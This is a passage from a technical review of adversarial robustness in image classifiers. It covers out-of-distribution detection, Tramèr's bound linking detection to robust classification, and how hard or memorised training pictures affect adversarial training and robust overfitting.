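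An older type of detector, which combined the kernel density of Feinman and colleagues with the network's confidence, did far worse in the same test. After tuning on one-step examples for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it had an AUROC of 0.16 on the repeated-step attack, so it usually rated attacked pictures as more normal than clean ones. One likely reason is that the detector had learned to treat low confidence as a sign of attack, whereas repeated steps can make a network very confident in the wrong answer.

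None of the attacks in these tests took the detector into account.

### Training on pictures of other things

Grosse and colleagues added an "outlier" class to a digit classifier and filled it with adversarial examples. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, filled the extra class with natural OOD images instead and used no adversarial examples in training. Their approach tests the shared-detector idea more directly, because the network cannot learn the traces of a particular attack.

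For MNIST, the extra class contained 10,000 pictures of printed letters. For CIFAR-10, it contained 30,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, excluding categories that resemble CIFAR-10 classes. The networks put 99.96% of the remaining letters and 95.36% of the remaining CIFAR-100 pictures in the extra class. These test pictures came from the same sources as the training pictures, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of OOD input.

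They then tested one-step adversarial examples made on a different network. The targeted version of the attack pushes inputs toward the class to which the network gives the lowest probability.

| Dataset and attack | Rejected | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step | 65.2% | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| MNIST, one step, targeted | 95.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |
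| CIFAR-10, one step, targeted | 39.1% | 49.1% | 11.8% |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network misclassified 47.6% of the untargeted examples, so the extra class roughly halved the errors. It also lowered accuracy moderately, from 52.4% to 45.0% on the same examples and from 90.5% to 88.6% on clean pictures.

But the CIFAR-10 network rejected about 95% of natural out-of-distribution pictures and only 30% to 39% of adversarial ones. If both kinds of input were out-of-distribution in the same sense, the rates should be closer. Heavily perturbed digits may resemble printed letters more than slightly altered photographs resemble pictures of other objects.

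Abbasi and Gagné also attacked the new networks directly, with two gradient steps. The success rate of the untargeted attack fell from 91.9% to 37.4% on MNIST and from 89.2% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that more steps can raise these rates, but with larger perturbations.

### Softer labels for unrobust inputs

AR-AdaLS, which softens the training labels of easily attacked images, also affects confidence on OOD inputs. Qin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well their predictions separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 0.885 for AR-AdaLS, 0.832 for standard label smoothing and 0.821 for mixup. Networks trained with AR-AdaLS also assigned nearly all the probability to one class far less often on CIFAR-100.

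Label smoothing and mixup are not dedicated OOD detectors, so AR-AdaLS achieves only a little by beating them. Järve and colleagues tested detectors that use an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same pair of datasets. Distance to the nearest training pictures in feature space reached 0.897, and confidence after temperature scaling reached 0.872. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but AR-AdaLS seems to be only about as good as dedicated methods.

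It is also unclear how much of the gain came from sorting pictures by adversarial distance, because Qin and colleagues do not report this test for the version that softens all labels equally. As with the corrupted pictures, the gain would not show that unrobust inputs are outliers, because many CIFAR-100 pictures probably lie between the CIFAR-10 classes.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

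OOD inputs do not always land between classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes more confident as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction. The family includes most standard image classifiers of the time, whose units use the ReLU function, max(0, t), or a close variant. The argument has four steps:

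1. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Wherever the same units are active, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.
2. A network has finitely many units, so it divides the input space into finitely many such regions, each with flat sides. A straight line running outwards from the origin therefore enters a last region at some point and never leaves it.
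3. Inside the last region, each class's raw score changes at a constant rate along the line. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates, one class pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance.
4. Confidence depends on the lead through an exponential, so it approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the lead is half the distance travelled. The confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20. With temperature scaling, the confidence still approaches 1, but at greater distances. At a temperature of 3, it reaches 0.99995 at a distance of 60.

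Such an input is a robust outlier, like the one at +6 in the first two-bell-curve example, and a detector that flags low confidence will miss it. Unrobust inputs, which are close to the boundary, pose nearly the opposite problem, so the same explanation is unlikely to cover both.

The theorem requires an unlimited input space, whereas pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't apply directly to pictures for this reason, although in practice networks do give high confidence to many pictures unrelated to their training data. Not all classifiers have to behave this way. In a radial basis function network, each raw score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs. When an input is far from all the training inputs, every raw score is close to zero and the classes get almost equal probabilities.

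For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising high confidence on them. This was not enough, because the networks were still very confident on images close to the noise. They therefore searched around each noise image for the point of highest confidence, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and penalised the confidence there:

average loss on the training data + λ · E[ max over u near Z of log(confidence at u) ],

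where Z is a random noise image and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is adversarial training applied to OOD inputs. It lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated datasets, and in some cases on adversarial examples made from ordinary pictures. The last result is modest support for a shared remedy, though "some cases" is far from a dependable defence.

### When strange pictures get high likelihoods

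Several well-known generative models trained only on CIFAR-10 give images of house numbers a high likelihood, though one would expect a low one. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025), in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*, compared their own models with published results. The table shows AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Pictures to detect | Glow | PixelCNN++ | Earlier typicality test | Earlier diffusion model (VDM) | Li and colleagues' best model |
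|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Single-colour pictures | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An AUROC of 0.24 means that Glow scored the house number as more normal than the CIFAR-10 picture in about three out of four pairs. PixelCNN++, a successor to the model in PixelDefend, scored almost all single-colour pictures as more normal than the pictures it was trained on.

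Järve and colleagues give two reasons for failures of this kind. First, likelihood mostly reflects low-level detail. A smooth picture scores well whatever it shows, because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. Adversarial speckle is harder to predict, so it scored badly in PixelDefend. Second, in high dimensions the region of highest density may contain no data, as at the centre of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian.

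A typicality test responds to the second problem by rejecting likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of M inputs, the statistic is

| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H |,

where H is the model's entropy, the average value of −log p(x) over its own samples. For the Gaussian, −log p(x) varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The sample that was shrunk by a tenth differs from the average by about 292 nats, more than seven standard deviations, so the test flags it despite its high density.

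The test completely solves the problem of single-colour pictures, but its AUROC on house numbers was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. It can't detect an OOD picture with an ordinary likelihood, and a wide range of likelihoods is ordinary because photographs vary so much in smoothness. Larger batches reduce the random variation in the average, but Li and colleagues tested one picture at a time, which is the hardest setting.

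They also used the typicality statistic with their own models, which describe a picture at several scales, from coarse to fine. The best one raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.74. A better model of the data helps, but the result is still well below what Lee and colleagues reported for feature distance in 2018.

Järve and colleagues asked whether using pixels caused the problem. They trained a diffusion model on the hidden-layer features of a ResNet-18 and used its likelihoods directly. The AUROC was 0.933 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The next table compares this approach with two others on the same features. Near-OOD datasets resemble the training data in content, while far-OOD datasets differ more obviously.

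| AUROC using ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Distance to nearest training inputs | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10, likelihood in feature space was nearly as good as the best detectors. On ImageNet-200, it was close to chance for near-OOD inputs, and a single Gaussian did better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or undertrained for the dataset's 200 classes. They may well be right, but a detector that fails whenever its density model fits badly is risky, because the user may not know how well the model fits.

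Density depends on the space in which it is measured, as with the saturated pictures of Ding and colleagues. It is therefore incomplete to say that adversarial examples have low density without saying in which space.

### Robust detection and robust classification

Attackers, unlike natural OOD inputs, can adapt to a detector. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2026 and completely evaded a recent detector for single inputs. Attackers can also start from an OOD input. Stutz and colleagues made distal adversarial examples from random noise, and most of them got past the confidence threshold of an adversarially trained network.

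Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to expect such failures. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every perturbed version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never needs to reject and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly attacked input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

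1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′.

The search always succeeds on inputs where the detector is robust. The attacker moved x by at most ε/2, so x lies within the search area, and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust up to that distance and has accepted x′, so the label it gives x′ must be right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

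The theorem gives a way to check whether a claimed detection result is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier with much higher robust accuracy than the best at the time. The table shows four detectors already discussed.

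| Detector | Dataset | Claimed robust accuracy with detection, at distance ε | Best robust classifier, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |

Either these simple statistical tests contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or they would fail against stronger attacks. Tramèr considers the second far more likely, because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and later work broke many of the detectors. The original measurements may be accurate for those fixed attacks, but the check shows that they are poor estimates of the worst case.

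The argument's main limit is computation. Step 2 searches for an accepted input in a space with thousands of dimensions, which is generally intractable for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't produce a usable classifier, and practical robust detectors could still exist where practical robust classifiers don't. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computation when classifying an input. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the bottleneck seems to be data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. These points make a large advantage for detection implausible but don't rule it out.

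Detectors can still tolerate perturbations twice as large as classifiers can. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into an equally inefficient detector robust at ε. Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately developed, efficient detector had 37% at 8/255.

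## What learning atypical inputs does to accuracy and to robustness

A large enough neural network can fit every image in its training set, including rare, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Fitting the rare ones can improve accuracy on new images in ordinary training. However, several teams have found that fitting atypical images during adversarial training lowers robust accuracy. The effect is often small, and the teams disagree about which images cause it.

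### Why fitting rare pictures can improve accuracy

Memorisation means getting a training picture right only because it was in the training set. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measured it with the memorisation score mentioned earlier. If D is a training set that contains the picture xᵢ with label yᵢ, the score is

P( f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | f trained on D ) − P( f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | f trained on D without xᵢ ).

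The probabilities reflect the random elements of training, such as the initial weights. If 98% of networks trained with a picture label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.78. A typical picture scores close to zero, because a network can learn to label it correctly from the rest of the data.

Feldman argued that accurate learning can require memorisation when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of picture that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, and a training set of 50,000 pictures. About 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once. If one example is enough to recognise others of the same kind, a network that fits those 368 pictures will be about 0.74 percentage points more accurate on test data than one that ignores them. But a single odd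 picture could equally be mislabelled, and it is impossible to determine which from the picture alone. A training method that benefits from fitting rare pictures will therefore tend to fit mislabelled ones too.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this by estimating memorisation scores from many networks trained on random subsets of the data. Removing highly memorised pictures from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

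Carlini and colleagues found no such effect for single digits in MNIST. They trained many networks, each with one training digit left out, and saw no statistically significant change in the predictions for any test digit. This is only weak evidence against the long-tail argument, because if a kind of digit appears once among 60,000 training digits, we should expect only about 0.17 digits of that kind in a test set of 10,000.

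In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) list the memorisation score as one way to identify hard examples, which are training inputs that networks learn late or often get wrong. Computing the score would take too much computation, because it requires training networks with and without each picture, so they instead counted how often a network misclassified each picture during training. (This is not the Lee team that designed the Mahalanobis detector.)

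### Choosing pictures when data are limited

Carlini and colleagues asked which pictures are most useful when a network can train on only some of them. They ranked each training set by adversarial distance, trained networks on slices of 5,000 consecutive pictures from the ranking, and measured accuracy on the whole test set. An "outlier" in these experiments is therefore any input that is easy to attack, whatever the reason.

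On MNIST, training on the 5,000 least typical digits gave an accuracy of nearly 99%, the highest of any slice of the typicality ranking. On CIFAR-10, the best slice was pictures 30,000 to 35,000 in the ranking, starting at the 60th percentile of typicality, and it gave 77%. On Fashion-MNIST, pictures from the middle of the ranking also gave better results than those from either extreme.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that almost all of MNIST is so easy that a network learns most from the odd digits. In the other two datasets, many outliers are ambiguous, misleading or mislabelled. Wrong labels alone could explain much of the outliers' poor performance. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the pictures in a slice, accuracy fell by about 10%, however typical the slice was. The least typical slice contained a similar share of memorised exceptions.

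Which pictures were more useful for training also depended on the amount of data. A second experiment compared networks trained on the k most typical pictures with networks trained on the k least typical, for different values of k. On MNIST, the least typical digits were better at every size. On the other datasets, typical pictures were better for small training sets, but outliers became more useful beyond about 10,000 pictures for Fashion-MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. This fits the long-tail argument, because a network that has already learned the common patterns gains little from more typical pictures. Networks trained only on typical pictures were extremely accurate on typical test pictures, so their errors were mostly on the unusual ones.

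Other ways of ranking pictures give similar results. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, split CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 according to how reliably networks learned each picture during adversarial training. In ordinary training, the less reliably learned half gave higher clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues used smaller sets of 10,000, below Carlini's crossover point, and the easiest pictures gave slightly higher accuracy than the hardest (78.46% against 77.60%).

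Carlini and colleagues also measured robustness as the average max-norm adversarial distance. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on typical slices were about twice as robust as those trained on outlier slices. On MNIST, the difference was not significant. They attribute the gain to simpler decision boundaries.

But the networks trained on typical slices were only about as robust as a network trained on all the data. The full dataset contains every outlier, so including outliers is not enough to halve a network's robustness. Outliers may have that effect only when they make up most of the training set, or the larger dataset may compensate for them. These networks also had no adversarial training, and doubling a very small distance can still leave almost every picture vulnerable at the usual attack limit.

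### Removing hard pictures from adversarial training

Lee and colleagues directly tested how hard pictures affect adversarial training. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a fairly large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and compared the results when they removed the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest pictures. The table shows robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong automated attack.

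| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The clean results again fit the long-tail argument. The easiest pictures were redundant for clean accuracy, while removing the hardest ones lowered it by about 2.5 percentage points. Robust accuracy showed the reverse pattern, rising by 1.56 points without the hardest pictures even though the network had a fifth less data.

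Robust accuracy improved until Lee and colleagues had removed about 20% of the pictures, and then began to decline. The benefit also depended on the size of the attack. In a separate test, they trained on all the data for 90 epochs, then without the hardest 10% for the last 20. They did this with both standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that trains on clean pictures and penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions.

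| Perturbation limit | Standard, all pictures | Standard, hardest 10% removed | TRADES, all pictures | TRADES, hardest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 54.08% | 54.64% |
| 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 73.50% | 73.32% |
| 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 84.29% | 83.69% |

Removing hard pictures lowered robust accuracy for both methods at the smallest perturbation limit. A classifier that has to withstand only tiny perturbations apparently benefits from hard pictures much as an ordinary one does.

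Before training a smaller network, a ResNet-18, Dong and colleagues removed the 20% of CIFAR-10 training pictures that are learned least reliably. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.18% to 49.35% for TRADES. For standard adversarial training it rose only from 48.12% to 48.24%, a gain of 12 test pictures out of 10,000.

Their comparison with random removal is stronger evidence. Removing pictures at random rapidly lowered robust accuracy. But when they removed the least reliably learned pictures first, standard adversarial training lost less than one percentage point of robust accuracy with up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) gone. So these pictures contributed very little to robustness, even where they did no clear harm.

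Network size also matters. Dong and colleagues found that removing the worst 20% of pictures helped less as they made networks deeper, and eventually hurt a WideResNet-34-10. They suggest that a small network cannot learn every picture robustly, so it does better without the most difficult ones. If so, whether a picture is harmful depends partly on the network.

A weak attack can hide the benefit of removing hard examples. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% at 8/255, robust accuracy fell slightly under a standard repeated-step attack, from 56.44% to 56.18%, but rose under the stronger attack. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern and called it robustness overestimation. Under a repeated-step attack, networks trained on unreliably learned pictures looked more robust than they were, even when the attack used 1,000 steps.

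Dong and colleagues traced some of this overestimation to pairs of similar classes. They added 500 unreliably learned pictures from a class to 10,000 reliably learned ones. Adding ships or airplanes alone widened the gap between the two attacks only a little, but adding both widened it substantially. Adding airplanes and horses, which look less alike, did not have this effect. They attribute the wider gap to similar features in the ambiguous pictures from the two classes, which make it harder for a gradient-based attack to find the most damaging direction.

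### Why attacks make hard pictures harder

Lee and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to explain why hard pictures matter more in adversarial training. Its weights w have length 1, and for a correctly classified input with label +1, the raw score is the distance d to the decision boundary. The gradient that this input contributes to training is then roughly proportional to

1 − σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

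An attack of size ε reduces d to d − ε. If a hard input has d = 1, an easy one has d = 5, and the attack has ε = 1, the hard input's value rises from 0.27 to 0.50, while the easy input's rises from 0.007 to 0.018. The attack therefore makes training depend even more on the hard input. Lee and colleagues prove that this gap grows whenever ε is less than the average of the two distances, assuming that all inputs have about the same length.

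In this model, a hard input is defined as one close to the boundary, so it is also unrobust. The result therefore holds whether or not the hard input is rare. For real networks, the researchers measured the average distance between the output probabilities and the correct label. As they increased the perturbation limit used in training, this error grew markedly for the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures but stayed small at every limit for the 10,000 easiest.

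The difference is clearest in networks trained only on hard pictures. The next table gives results for networks trained on just the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest pictures.

| Perturbation limit | Easiest: clean accuracy | Easiest: robust accuracy | Hardest: clean accuracy | Hardest: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
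| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The two sets were almost equally useful for ordinary training. At 8/255, the network trained on the hardest pictures had a robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

These figures conflict with a finding by Dong and colleagues that, on the most reliably learned 10% of CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave about the same clean accuracy as ordinary training, or slightly better. In the table above, it lowered clean accuracy by almost 17 points even on the easiest pictures. The difference in rankings may partly explain this. Dong and colleagues selected pictures that networks classified correctly under attack, and a picture that is easy when unaltered need not be easy under attack. The networks and the sizes of the training sets also differed, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy probably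 depends on more than the quality of the pictures.

### Right when included, wrong when left out

To find out whether hard pictures teach a network anything general, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another on the 45,000 pictures left after removing the 5,000 hardest. When they attacked both networks on those 5,000 pictures, the network trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, while the other scored 0%. When they repeated the experiment with the 5,000 easiest pictures, the network trained without them still classified a substantial share correctly under attack.

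This looks like a memorisation score close to 1 for every hard picture, but this test, unlike Feldman's, removes all 5,000 pictures together. If two pictures show the same unusual aircraft, each might help a network recognise the other. Removing both would then make each look more memorised than it is.

The selection also makes a low score likely, because Lee and colleagues chose pictures that a network had often got wrong during training. A network that has never seen those pictures will probably get them wrong too. The result is still informative, because the hard pictures could have been merely slow to learn, and the network could eventually have learned to recognise some of them by training on the other 45,000.

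Lee and colleagues conclude that hard pictures lack robust features, meaning patterns that still predict the label under attack. They reason that a network trained on the other pictures would otherwise have recognised some of the hard ones. But a picture could have a robust feature that no other training picture shares. An oddly shaped aircraft might have a clear outline that survives any small perturbation, yet a network that has never seen that outline could misclassify it. Accuracy on such a picture would also go from 0% to 100% when it was included in training, and learning it would help the network classify similar aircraft in the test set. The experiment therefore can't distinguish useless memorisation from the useful memorisation Feldman describes.

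### A toy model with a memorised feature

Lee and colleagues also built a mathematical model to explain why hard examples reduce robustness. There are two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1, and each input has three kinds of feature:

- A robust feature, x₀, is drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. The attack can move any feature by up to ε, and ε is smaller than η, so the feature still points to the right class on average.
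- Many non-robust features have mean βηy, where βη is smaller than ε. An attack can reverse their average direction.
- A memorisation feature is zero in normal examples. In hard examples, it has mean ηy during training but only βηy in new inputs.

Hard examples have no robust feature, so x₀ is zero. They have the non-robust features and the memorisation feature.

Suppose η = 2, βη = 0.5 and ε = 1. Under attack, the non-robust features have an average of −0.5 in the direction of the correct class, so adversarial training gives them zero weight. The memorisation feature still has an average of +1 in training, so it gets a positive weight. With m normal and n hard examples, the weights are

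w₀ = m / √(m² + n²) for the robust feature,

w_mem = n / √(m² + n²) for the memorisation feature.

For 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, these are 0.97 and 0.24. On new hard inputs, the memorisation feature gives the right answer about 69% of the time without an attack, but only 31% with one. A network trained without hard examples would have no usable feature on such inputs and would guess with 50% accuracy. Training on hard examples therefore raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy on new hard inputs, much as in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

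This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that the memorisation feature looks robust in training but is not robust in new inputs, so an attack is bound to mislead a network that relies on it. If some hard examples had a rare robust feature that carried over to new inputs, as in the long-tail argument, learning those examples could improve robustness.

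Another oddity of the model is that all hard examples share one memorisation feature, so learning from one hard picture changes the network's answer on every other. Memorised details, such as an unusual background, usually belong to a particular picture, whereas the shared feature behaves more like a misleading pattern common to many hard pictures. If each hard example had its own feature, memorising it would not affect new inputs.

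Lee and colleagues also claim that hard examples reduce both clean and robust accuracy on normal inputs. Their proof requires a non-zero bias b, a constant added to the score, and keeps it fixed as n grows. But the two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other, so the best bias is zero. With b = 0, the score of a normal input is a positive number times x₀. Adding hard examples changes that number but keeps it positive, so the sign of the score doesn't change and accuracy on normal inputs stays the same.

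Even with a bias of 0.5, adding 10,000 hard examples to 40,000 normal ones in this example lowers robust accuracy on normal inputs only from about 81.2% to 81.1%. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues removed the same number of hard pictures from CIFAR-10, overall robust accuracy rose by 1.56 percentage points. The derivation also assumes that every input has a length of at most 1, which can't be guaranteed when features are drawn from bell curves. The toy model usefully describes how memorisation could mislead a robust classifier, but evidence that this happens has to come from the experiments.

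### What causes robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures often peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. It typically starts when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, drops partway through training. Stopping training at the peak avoids the decline but doesn't explain why it happens.

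Lee and colleagues tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 pictures during training. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hardest training pictures began to rise and robust test accuracy quickly began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest pictures did not change, so they are unlikely to have caused the fall in test accuracy. Both changes were steeper at larger perturbation limits.

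Two changes happening together don't show that one causes the other, so the removal experiments matter here. Dong and colleagues rank each training picture by its learning stability, the share of the T training epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack:

s(x) = (1/T) · (number of epochs t with fₜ(x + δ) = y).

The rankings were averaged over ten training runs to reduce noise. Pictures with low stability are called "low-quality", though they are valuable for ordinary training.

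Adversarial training on the more stable half of CIFAR-10 produced almost no robust overfitting, while training on the less stable half produced much more. Removing the least stable pictures from the full dataset eliminated the overfitting once about 30% of the data was gone for standard adversarial training, or 50% for TRADES. Removing the same number of pictures at random usually did not. A shortage of data can't explain the overfitting, because the network overfitted less with fewer pictures.

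Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reached a similar conclusion with a different ranking. They recorded each picture's loss under attack, averaged it over all epochs to get L̄(x), and compared it with the average loss of a random picture x̃ from the same dataset:

d(x) = P( L̄(x) < L̄(x̃) ) + ½ · P( L̄(x) = L̄(x̃) ).

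The score is close to 0 for the hardest pictures and 1 for the easiest. ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 of the easiest pictures, with equal numbers from each class, showed no robust overfitting. Networks trained on the same number of random pictures showed some, and those trained on the hardest pictures showed severe overfitting and failed to learn a robust classifier. The differences between easy and hard sets were much smaller under ordinary training, or under adversarial training with only a one-step attack.

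When Liu and colleagues trained a network on all of CIFAR-10, its loss fell early for the easiest tenth of the pictures and late for the hardest tenth. Robust test error rose during the late phase. When they started with the easiest pictures and added progressively harder ones to the training set, robust accuracy could still improve, but only if they stopped training early. This suggests that a network can learn something useful from hard pictures before it fits them completely.

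Liu and colleagues also offer two theoretical explanations. The first concerns linear classifiers and data from several groups, in which the classes lie closer together in the harder groups. If a network trains on one group, its error on a test group with class means at distance r from the centre is

P( Z > r · g − ε ),

where Z follows a standard bell curve and g is larger when the training group is easier. Suppose r = 3, and g is 0.9 after easy training and 0.5 after hard training. Without an attack, the errors are 0.3% and 6.7%. With ε = 1, they are 4.5% and 30.9%, so the disadvantage of training on hard inputs grows from about 6 points to 26.

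However, Liu and colleagues prove that adversarial training in this linear model ends at the same classifier as ordinary training, the one with the widest margin between the training classes. The growing disadvantage of hard inputs therefore comes from the attack at test time, not from a difference in what the two kinds of training learn. The result also compares training only on hard inputs with training only on easy ones, so it doesn't show what happens in the usual case, when hard inputs are added to easy ones.

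Liu and colleagues' second explanation covers more general networks and uses the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. A large constant allows small perturbations to have large effects. They derive a minimum value for the constant that rises with the difficulty of the training data, the perturbation limit, and how closely the network fits the training labels.

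Exact constants are too hard to compute for deep networks, so the figures here are estimated upper bounds. At 8/255, the estimate was about 39 times as large for a network trained on the hardest 10,000 pictures as for one trained on the easiest, and at 2/255 it was about 12 times as large. The trend agrees with the theory, though an upper bound can be far above the true value.

In this second theorem, difficulty means uncertainty about an input's label. This definition fits an ambiguous picture, which people might reasonably label in different ways, much better than a rare but clear one. It also connects hard examples to implicit label noise, another proposed cause.

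### Perturbations that make a label wrong

Adversarial training perturbs a picture but keeps its original label, on the assumption that a small perturbation cannot change what the picture shows. This assumption may fail for ambiguous pictures. Dong and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit of 8/255. The most stable pictures still clearly showed their original class, while the least stable took on visible characteristics of the class the network predicted. At the usual limit, the change would presumably be weaker but could still leave some pictures with doubtful labels.

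Dong and colleagues took the best adversarially trained network and continued training it for 30 epochs with attacks that pushed pictures towards one chosen class. They tried this with "airplane", "automobile" and "ship". Each time, robust accuracy on the chosen class in the test set fell much more than accuracy on the other classes they compared. The difference was insignificant when they continued training only on stable pictures.

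A plausible mechanism is that the attack adds real airplane features to an ambiguous picture of, for example, a ship, while the network is still trained to output "ship". The network then learns that those features are no longer good evidence of an airplane. The same three researchers developed this idea in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2022), arguing that perturbations distort the true label while training still uses the original one. This noise can exist even if every original label is correct, which matters because Dong and colleagues found that their least stable pictures were not simply labelling errors.

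A separate experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this account. They replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures with random ones and compared the result with leaving those pictures out. They measured accuracy at the end of training.

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
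| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Randomising the labels of the hardest pictures lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, so the original labels were clearly useful there. For robust accuracy, the original labels were barely better than random ones, and leaving the pictures out was better than either. When the researchers gave random labels to the 5,000 easiest pictures, robust accuracy fell steadily during training. Under strong attacks, then, the labels of the hardest pictures act roughly like noise, even though they are informative about the clean versions.

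Lee and colleagues also cite *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), which found that networks can fit adversarial examples that have random labels, and suggested that memorising labels given with complete certainty may cause robust overfitting. This suggestion is compatible with implicit label noise, because a network has to memorise the label wherever it disagrees with the perturbed picture.

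### Hard pictures or pictures with small losses?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict these findings in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They attribute robust overfitting to some of the training pictures with small losses, which the network already fits well. Their remedy is to stop the network from fitting these pictures even more closely.

The disagreement may partly come from how each team ranks its pictures.

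| Work | Measure used for ranking | Pictures held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | How often the network was wrong over the course of training | Those most often wrong |
| Dong and colleagues | Share of epochs with a correct answer under attack | Those with the lowest share |
| Liu and colleagues | Loss under attack, averaged over all epochs | Those with the highest average loss |
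| Yu and colleagues | Loss under attack at the current point in training | Some of those with small losses |

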